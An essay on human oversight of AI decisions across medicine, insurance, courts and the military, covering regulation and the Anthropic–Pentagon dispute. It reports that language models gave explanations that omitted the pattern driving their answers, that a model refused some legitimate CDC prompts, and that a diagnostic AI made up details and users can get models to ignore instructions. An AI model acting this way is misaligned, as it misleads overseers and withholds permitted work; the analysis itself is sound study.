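*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require, so the policies legitimise faulty and controversial systems without fixing them. For example, an agency can make a dubious risk score acceptable by promising that an official will review every case, even though the official may be unable to detect the score's errors. The law can strengthen the incentive to add human review. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company can avoid the restrictions on fully automated decisions by giving a person a genuine part in making them.

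Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could adopt the system.

The radiologists who were usually right to override their AI show that some people can supervise some systems well, which is evidence against the broadest version of Green's claim. But they also support the proposal, because the evidence about their overrides justifies relying on them. An agency with no such evidence about its own staff cannot justify relying on them by citing the radiologists' record.

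One reply to Green is that better interfaces could make oversight work. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the AI's, an improvement Green also considers, though this would use up much of the time the AI saves. Bainbridge proposed that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria they can follow, at a pace they can match, even if this is technically less efficient. Just adding an explanation is less promising, since explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected.

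Another response is to review a sample thoroughly instead of every case superficially. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 minutes for the 1,000 cases, 50 of which contain errors. At one minute per case, the reviewer might catch 30 percent of the errors, or 15. At ten minutes per case, the reviewer could check a random 100 cases and might catch 90 percent of the roughly five errors among them. Reviewing everything prevents more harm that day, but sampling gives a better idea of how often the AI is wrong and why, so the hospital can repair or withdraw it. The estimate is still rough, because five errors in 100 cases are compatible with a true error rate of about 2 to 11 percent. The AI also decides the other 900 cases alone, so the hospital should describe this arrangement as replacement with an audit, not as human review.

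### Review after the AI has gathered the facts

A third reply is to let the AI collect the information and have a person decide afterwards, without the pressure of a live conversation. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with a version of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot. The system questioned patients by text but was not allowed to give them a diagnosis or advice. It then drafted a case summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. A supervising doctor could read the full conversation, edit any of these drafts, and either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

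The researchers had patient actors play each of 60 invented cases three times. The AI took the history in one performance, a doctor with little experience of independent practice in another, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant in the third. Twenty doctors with more experience supervised all three groups without knowing which cases came from the AI, and other doctors rated the results.

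| | AI | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Good overall quality after supervision | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Cases where the supervisor's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The AI did the best preparatory work, but supervision did not reliably improve it. The supervisors' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. They approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 percent of cases, yet the raters thought 43.3 percent of the messages had the wrong edits or lacked necessary ones. Supervision took about 40 percent less time than doctors had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study, but the supervisors found it demanding, partly because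 the AI's notes were long.

These supervisors were competent and had authority to refuse. They also didn't know when they were reviewing an AI, so deference to machines cannot explain the result. But they lacked independent information. They could check the summary against the patient's words in the transcript, but the transcript contained only answers to questions the AI had asked, and the AI had missed more than a third of the warning signs.

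The study may still underestimate what supervision can do. The supervisors had no special training, the clinic was imaginary, and supervisors and raters sometimes disagreed about what a good note should contain. The ratings also captured some useful edits poorly. Supervisors consistently corrected details the AI had made up, and often added advice to seek more urgent care. Early-career doctors may also do better in a real clinic than in an unfamiliar text chat where they weren't allowed to give advice. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which funded the study.

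In interviews, supervisors said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. A short call would let a doctor ask about a warning sign the AI had missed, but it would use up some of the time the arrangement saves.

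## Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

Even if an AI system made fewer harmful errors than any doctor, judge or soldier, and human supervision only made its decisions worse, there could still be reasons for a person to decide. Somebody may need to answer for the harm. The people affected may have a right to reasons and an appeal. Perhaps only a human has the standing to take life or liberty, and perhaps no rule fits every case.

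### Who answers for the harm

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap in 2004. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee its behaviour.
2. Nobody can fully foresee what a learning machine will do, because that depends on what it has learned as well as on what its programmers wrote.
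3. Such machines can therefore do harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thought society must either stop using these machines or accept the responsibility gap. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering, the programmers may have warned that it could happen, the commander could not have predicted it, and nobody can punish a machine that doesn't suffer. Sparrow held that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for its deaths, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

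The best objection is that people can be responsible for releasing something unpredictable. Someone who keeps a tiger is responsible if it bites a visitor, even though they could not have known which visitor it would bite. Similarly, a hospital that lets a sepsis system decide, knowing that it misses one case in 100, has chosen to accept those misses. The law can also make providers and deployers pay without proof of fault, as many countries already do with makers of defective products.

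People who worry about a responsibility gap reply that compensation is not the same as blame. Parents whose child has died may want somebody to admit the mistake, and an insurer's payment won't give them that. But doctors also make reasonable mistakes that nobody deserves blame for, and a hospital can decide in advance that the executive who approved the system must answer for its error rate. The argument is therefore a good reason to make someone answerable, though it gives less support to having that person decide every case.

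Making the AI itself answerable would not help. In a speech to AI scientists on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV warned that granting AI legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to confront a faceless entity (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026).

Putting a person back in charge can make things worse if that person has no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because an indicator light showed only what signal the valve had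 received, not whether it had closed. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

A night doctor who approves sepsis orders for three wards on a phone is in a similar position. If a child dies, the hospital can name the doctor who signed, even though the doctor had neither the time nor the information to prevent the death. It would be fairer to blame whoever decided that one doctor could cover three wards.

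### Reasons and appeals

An organisation that takes away someone's liberty or livelihood owes that person reasons, and a hearing before somebody who can change the result. If an AI can provide neither, a person should decide. Reasons help accuracy by exposing mistakes, but giving them is also a matter of respect, because a defendant who receives only a score has no reasoning to dispute. Article 22 of the GDPR protects this interest by giving people a right to contest certain automated decisions.

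One objection is that people often make up their reasons afterwards. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none spontaneously mentioned its position. Language models have a similar weakness. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to answer A to new questions, but almost never mentioned the pattern in their written explanations.

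A stated reason can be useful even if it did not cause the decision. A judge who writes that a defendant must stay in jail because she missed two earlier hearings has made a claim that the defendant's lawyer can check, and has set a standard that other defendants can cite. But a court could also commit itself to reasons that an AI had written, so this does not show that a person must make the original decision.

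The other objection is that people can appeal against an AI's decision too. An appeal to a human may work better than routine supervision, because the person appealing can supply facts the AI never had. OQ, the woman whose loan application TeamBank rejected, could have told a loan officer about her mortgage record.

However, few people appeal. KFF, a US health policy organisation, found that patients appealed against fewer than 1 percent of the claims denied by insurers on the federal marketplace in 2023. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses 100 treatments, ten of the patients appeal and reviewers correct nine of the refusals. The other 91 patients still go without treatment. Low appeal rates greatly strengthen the case for having a person check refusals before they take effect.

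### Standing to take life or liberty

Some people would object to a machine that sentences prisoners or chooses whom to kill, however accurate it was and however good the appeals. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Taking someone's life or liberty wrongs them unless whoever decides can grasp what they stand to lose.
2. An AI cannot grasp this, because it has no life or liberty of its own.
3. A person must therefore decide, even if an AI would make fewer mistakes.

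Leo XIV gave a religious argument for leaving some decisions to humans in his October speech. Quoting his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, he said that AI systems have no body, do not experience joy or pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. He concluded that "certain decisions must never be delegated" (English translation from Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He also urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

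The rule he then stated is less strict than that phrase. It requires decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. Letting a machine decide might satisfy this rule if a person watches it and can stop it in time.

There are secular versions too. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines lack both morality and mortality and so should not have power over human life and death. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson base their version on equality between citizens. They argue that people who judge others should be liable to judgement themselves. A program could not meet this condition because it could not one day be a defendant, as a human judge could. This version has the advantage of not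 depending on whether an AI has experiences, which may be very hard to settle.

The main reply is that the victim of an avoidable error has a claim too. Suppose judges wrongly jail 50 of every 1,000 defendants and an AI would wrongly jail 30. Keeping the judges then means wrongly jailing 20 more people so that all 1,000 can have a human judge. Those 20 would take little comfort in knowing that someone had understood the gravity of jailing them. And a judge who spends only a few minutes on a bail hearing may not have thought much about that gravity.

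Defenders can answer that nobody knows beforehand who the 20 will be. Each defendant's risk of wrongful detention rises by 2 percentage points, and some might accept that risk to have a person judge them. A court could let defendants choose, but the people a released defendant might hurt would have no say.

The argument from standing is more convincing for decisions to harm someone deliberately than for decisions to help them. A prisoner has reason to care who passes sentence, whereas a child with sepsis mainly needs the right drug quickly. It would be perverse to give the child worse treatment so that a human could choose it.

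### Discretion and conflicts of value

People who write rules cannot foresee every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but somebody has to decide whether it covers a child's toy car. Advocates of human discretion argue that an AI applies choices its developers made in advance, so a person must be free to depart from the usual answer when a case raises facts or conflicts nobody considered. For example, a bail algorithm might correctly rate a defendant as likely to miss a hearing without taking into account that she is the only carer for her dying father.

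Discretion also allows bias and inconsistency. A judge who makes an exception for one carer may refuse it to another who is poorer or has a foreign accent. Mullainathan's account of the New York courts suggests that different judges treat similar defendants very differently. A general-purpose language model can also read a letter about the dying father and take it into account, even if its developers never thought of such a case, so it is no longer true that machines only follow fixed rules.

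But being able to consider the letter doesn't determine how much it should count. How to weigh a father's last weeks against a missed hearing is a question of value, so predicting more accurately who will miss a hearing doesn't settle it. Judges now weigh such reasons inconsistently, which is unfair to some defendants. A single model might apply the same weight each time, but if that weight were wrong, it would be wrong in every court that used the model, and the provider might have chosen it without telling anyone.

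As a compromise, lawmakers could set the usual weights in public and let judges depart from them in unusual cases, with written reasons. The court could then check whether judges make exceptions more readily for some groups than for others, which would make misuse of this discretion easier to detect. Judges would still need enough time to recognise an unusual case.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. It has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in 2018, drawing on a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons. It has two conditions:

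- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also recognises that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

To meet the tracking condition, a sepsis system must respond to a doctor's reasons, for example by no longer recommending penicillin once a child's record shows an allergy. The tracing condition fails if the engineers understand the model but do not consider themselves responsible for what happens on the ward, while the doctor who is responsible for the treatment does not know when the model goes wrong.

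On this account, a person can control a system without being in the loop, because the system could meet both conditions while nobody is watching it.

The tracing condition could close the responsibility gap, because it requires an organisation to put someone in a position to answer for the system before using it. The account does less to satisfy the argument from standing, which requires a person to make the decision, not just shape the machine that makes it. The tracking condition also raises the question of whose reasons the system should respond to. A health insurer may want to limit costs while a patient's doctor wants a scan, and a system could respond perfectly to the insurer's reasons by refusing to pay for it.

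### Insurance refusals in California

Under California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, health insurers may not let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The act took effect on 1 January 2025, according to OPEN MINDS's *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) describes this as an individual determination for each member of the plan.

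Insurers can still use AI to help with these decisions. According to the California Legislature's (2025) summary of the bill, the software must base its output on specified information and treat patients fairly, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime. The ban covers refusals, delays and changes but not approvals, so an insurer can apparently still let software approve care by itself. This is sensible if the aim is to protect patients, because a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can leave someone untreated.

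Supporters of the bill gave reasons for a human decision that depended on accuracy and reasons that did not. One statement published by the office of Senator Becker, the bill's author, said that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history and can make erroneous or biased decisions. That reason would no longer hold if the algorithm became more accurate than the insurer's doctors. Another supporter, the president of the California Medical Association, said AI should never replace a physician's "expertise and compassion". Compassion could still be a reason for a human decision if the algorithm were more accurate, although an insurer's doctor who reads a file and never meets the patient has little chance to show it.

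The requirement for an individual decision matters because a doctor's signature alone is little evidence that the doctor considered the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. A refusal made that way would not meet SB 1120's standard, since nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would need the insurer's records to prove that doctors had signed refusals without reviewing the cases.

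### The use of force by the US military

The US military's rules on autonomous weapons are less strict about individual decisions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human in the loop, although people often say it does.

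The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some types need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding:

| Type of weapon | The person's part | Senior review |
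|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or specific group of targets | Not required |
| Autonomous but supervised, for defending bases, vehicles or vessels against equipment such as missiles | Can intervene and stop an engagement | Not required |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Activates the weapon | Not required |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Activates the weapon and may supervise it | Required |

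The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, but not the requirement for human judgement. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must stop or request more input from the operator. So the directive allows AI to replace a person's judgement about individual targets, but people must still decide whether to build the weapon, field it and use it within those limits.

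The standard's effect depends on what "appropriate" means. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the 2023 revision did not clarify wording inherited from 2012. The US Mission to the United Nations said in a 2016 statement, cited by Just Security, that the wording is deliberately vague because the right level of judgement varies with the situation. Vague wording is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defence and attacks on people, but it makes the standard hard to enforce. Allies also word their policies differently, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three formulations among Australia's coalition partners.

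The boundary between the categories is also unclear in practice. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a specific group under the directive. The tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking a target that a person selected. A commander might accept this search on an empty plain but forbid it near a village, and a swarm that could not distinguish the two situations would fail the tracking condition.

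The rules are also under revision. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported the president's order on 8 June. According to Just Security, the White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, whose definitions had also figured in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February.

Congress may put parts of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but clarify it by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, receive adequate data about it, intervene and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of how weapons selected their targets, and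 maintain a database of failures and near misses. These records would make it easier to trace a wrongful killing to the people responsible, whether operators or the officials who approved the weapon.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its one categorical ban would prevent any AI or autonomous system from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft omits a senator's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so an AI could still help choose targets.

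## How an intended purpose is written and who may set it

The EU AI Act makes it the provider's job to state what an AI system is for. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The definition covers what the provider says in advertisements and sales material as well as in the instructions and technical documentation. A company that markets a chatbot to hospitals as a diagnostic aid therefore can't escape the rules by saying in the manual that it is not for medical use.

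Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a nurse may well photograph a mole with software that suggests acne treatments. Staff on a busy day may also approve every suggestion without examining any patients, and a provider should plan for that even if the manual says that the doctor makes the final decision.

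### What the statement determines

The intended purpose determines how strictly the Act regulates a system. For example, the high-risk rules do not apply to software that assesses skin from photographs if a company sells it to a cosmetics shop to recommend moisturisers. If the company sells the same software to clinics to help choose acne treatments, it becomes a medical device that an outside body must assess, and therefore a high-risk AI system.

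Other uses are high-risk because the Act lists them in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people's credit and triaging emergency patients. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption never covers profiling, so a credit score like SCHUFA's would not qualify. A provider can still get lighter rules for some products by stating that they only do preparatory work, and a regulator would have to find out whether customers use them that way.

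The intended purpose also determines how providers must test a high-risk system, because the measures and thresholds have to suit that purpose. Providers must also assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. Suppose the software is tested on 1,000 photographs, and it correctly identifies 95 percent of the 900 that show acne and 60 percent of the 100 that show suspicious moles. If the purpose is "skin disease", the provider can report an accuracy of 91.5 percent without mentioning that the software got 40 moles wrong. If the purpose is acne, the relevant figure is 95 percent, and photographing a mole becomes a misuse that the provider has to prevent or warn about.

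The instructions for use must state the purpose, along with the system's accuracy and the circumstances in which use or misuse could be dangerous. Deployers must follow these instructions, which gives providers a reason to write the purpose narrowly, because a narrow purpose requires less testing and shifts blame to any hospital that goes beyond it. The rules on advertising and foreseeable misuse limit this tactic, since a provider can't deny responsibility for a use it promoted or should have expected.

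### When somebody changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose can become its provider. Suppose a hospital buys software that forecasts how many beds it will need, then uses it to choose which emergency patients doctors see first. Forecasting beds is not a high-risk use, but emergency triage is, so the hospital takes on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. An organisation also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider must give the new one information and help, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

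The rule makes sense because the hospital may be the only party that knows about the new use. It could also deter useful adaptations, since few hospitals have staff who can do a provider's work.

The law is less clear when the system was high-risk from the start. A hospital that uses an adult sepsis system on children breaks its duty to follow the instructions. The Act's definition of a substantial modification includes a change of intended purpose, but it also requires a change to the system. If nobody altered the software, the hospital could argue that it had made no substantial modification and so had not become the provider.

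None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 25 and the oversight requirements of Article 14. Makers of medical software must already state an intended purpose, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires one.

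### A US exemption that depends on augmentation

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on how much of the decision it leaves to a doctor. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final guidance from January. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

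1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and similar equipment.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support a healthcare professional, or give them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

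The law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA calls software that meets the conditions "non-device" decision support and regulates the rest as devices. Another firm, Frier Levitt, writes that the FDA does not allow exempt software to be designed to replace or direct a clinician's judgement. It adds that the FDA recommends labelling that identifies the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describes in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Labelling that follows this advice contains much of what a purpose statement needs.

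The conditions would probably sort some familiar products as follows:

| Software | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists guideline treatments for a doctor, using the patient's record, and cites its sources | Probably | The doctor can check the advice |
| Assesses acne from photographs for a doctor | No | It analyses medical images |
| Warns a ward that a child may be developing sepsis | Probably not | The decision is urgent |
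| Recommends a drug directly to a patient | No | The user is not a healthcare professional |

Urgency matters because a doctor with no time to review the software's reasons can only accept or reject its result. The 2026 guidance adds that the FDA will consider how time-critical the decision is and how far the software automates it, National Law Review reports. The guidance is more lenient in another respect, because the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. If only one treatment is suitable, listing others would help nobody. But the software itself may have determined that only one is suitable, and a doctor who sees no alternatives is less likely to question that.

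The fourth condition resembles the information test for telling augmentation from replacement, but it depends on what the provider intends, not on what doctors do. A program can qualify by showing its sources even if doctors in a busy clinic never open them. The FDA can examine a product's design but can't know every clinic's workload, so a test of intent is practical. The drawback is that software exempted because it is meant only to advise can end up settling decisions, even though the FDA has never reviewed its accuracy.

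### From a slogan to a specification

A provider might describe a product as software that "helps doctors manage skin disease". That could mean anything from reminding a dermatologist about a follow-up visit to deciding whether a mole needs a biopsy. Here is how a provider could turn it into a specification for a hypothetical acne tool:

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Users | Family doctors, and nurses qualified to prescribe, who have completed training on the tool |
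| Patients | People aged 12 to 40 whom the user has diagnosed with mild or moderate acne on the face |
| Inputs | Three photographs from the clinic, plus the patient's age, allergies, current medicines and any possible pregnancy |
| Decision influenced | Which of six creams or gels to start |
| Human role | The clinician examines the patient, records a first choice, reads the tool's suggestion and signs the prescription |
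| Exclusions | Moles, suspected cancers, other skin diseases, severe or scarring acne, pregnancy, and all tablets |
| Stopping conditions | The tool gives no suggestion if a photograph is blurred or an answer is missing. The clinic switches it off if a dermatologist finds more than two unsafe suggestions in a monthly sample of 100 |

Someone outside the company could check every line. The line on the decision also prevents the dangerous misunderstanding that the tool diagnoses acne. The tool only chooses among six creams, and the specification requires the clinician to make the diagnosis.

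The line on the human role matters just as much. If the provider changed "signs the prescription" to "can cancel the prescription within a day", the system could go from augmenting human judgement to replacing it, even with the same algorithm. A regulator who saw only the slogan would not notice the change.

Exclusions work only if somebody enforces them. The tool could ask about pregnancy and refuse to continue if the answer is yes, but a photograph of a mole is harder to screen out, so the provider would need to test what the tool does with one. Strict exclusions also shut out people who might benefit, such as a 45-year-old with the same mild acne. If clinicians often see such patients, some will enter a false age to get a suggestion. A provider that foresees this should test the tool on older patients and extend the age range, instead of relying on the warning. The specification would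 also need to state operating conditions, such as adequate lighting for the photographs.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing a system with a narrower choice of treatments and a much smaller role for doctors. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue a patient's original acne prescription without a doctor's visit. It may choose only from a short list of topical treatments, meaning those that patients put on their skin. As Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), physicians review its work in three stages:

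| Patients | What the physician does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | Human in the loop |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | Replacement with later review |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Replacement with an audit |

The human role therefore changes twice while the medical task stays the same. The short list makes this easier to justify, because choosing the wrong acne cream usually does little lasting harm. Treating something that isn't acne would be a more serious error, as would giving a drug to someone who shouldn't have it, such as a pregnant patient. Without a visit, the system may depend on the patient to mention the relevant fact.

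The number of patients a system has treated is weak evidence of safety by itself. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 percent, using a 95 percent confidence limit. If they find none among the first 500, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. The decision to loosen the review should therefore depend on what the physicians have found as well as on how many patients the system has treated.

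The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the purpose legal force. The state relaxes some of its rules for 12 months, but only for the services that the company described in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. This is a good response to worries about a responsibility gap, because the company that proposed the purpose has to answer for the results. The agreement leaves federal law in force and states that Utah does not endorse the technology.

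In this arrangement the company proposes a purpose, and a state office consults other agencies before deciding whether to allow it. In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and hypertension, if a licensed professional had already prescribed the drug. In a letter on 20 April, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. State officials replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), thanking the board for its expertise and setting out to address its concerns.

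The board's members know more about prescribing than an AI policy office does, but they belong to the profession whose work the system might replace. It seems reasonable to require the office to publish its answer to their objections, but not to give them a veto. Patients have an interest too, and neither body represents people who can't get an appointment.

### When a model has no single purpose

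A general-purpose language model can write a discharge letter, choose a skin cream and summarise a court file. Its provider can't list every use, let alone test each one. The AI Act deals with this partly by applying its rules to the products people build with the model. A company that turns a language model into an acne tool is the provider of that tool and must state its purpose. Article 25 also applies to general-purpose systems, so a hospital that starts using an ordinary chatbot for emergency triage can become the provider of a high-risk system.

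Between the model and the finished product, three kinds of document do some of the work of a purpose statement:

| Document | Who writes it | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The model's provider | Forbids certain uses | A use can be permitted without anyone having tested it |
| Contract | The provider and a customer | Sets terms for that customer | The provider may be unable to see a breach |
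| System instructions | Usually the company building a product | Tell the model its role and limits before each conversation | The model may not follow them |

A usage policy lists prohibited uses, whereas an intended purpose describes what the system is for. If a policy forbids weapons and fraud but does not mention acne, a clinic can't tell from it whether the model can choose a cream. System instructions come closer to an intended purpose, because a company can instruct the model to suggest only six listed treatments and refuse all other requests. But a model can misinterpret an instruction, and a user may get it to ignore one. Ordinary software that blocks any prescription outside the list is more reliable for a restriction this simple.

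According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic sets limits on its language model Claude by training it to behave in certain ways, monitoring the commercial version for harmful activity, and having customers agree to a usage policy. The policy rules out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

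These limits can conflict with a legitimate purpose. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. In the version for national security customers, Anthropic cannot see how the military uses the model or enforce the usage policy by technical means. Only the contract enforces the policy there, and the policy became the subject of a major dispute.

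### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of Defense was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department had asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

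Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The company accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

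The department argued that the law already limits what it may do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. Emil Michael, who led its negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic's chief executive told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026) supports the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for operations that depend on it.

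The exclusion on weapons is mainly a claim about reliability. A provider has useful evidence about that and might drop the exclusion for a more reliable model. The exclusion on surveillance also depends on what the law ought to forbid. A company has no special authority over that, though it can decline to sell. "Any lawful use" specifies no user, input or decision, so nobody could work out from it what to test. The department can reply that it tests each model before deployment and has separate rules for particular uses, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

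On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause, and the company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

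| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage and similar covert acts | Manipulating a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
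| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In the August case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. She also found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and that Hegseth had not properly considered less drastic measures. The department remained free to choose another supplier. In an earlier ruling in March (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*), the same court said it was not its role to answer the public policy question of who should decide which uses are safe. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal against the August decision.

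The appeals court reached the opposite result under the broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the definition depends on what the company does. Even without a remote switch, Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the department can't keep using old versions forever. The judges also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. They had "no quarrel" with the August court's conclusions about the narrower law.

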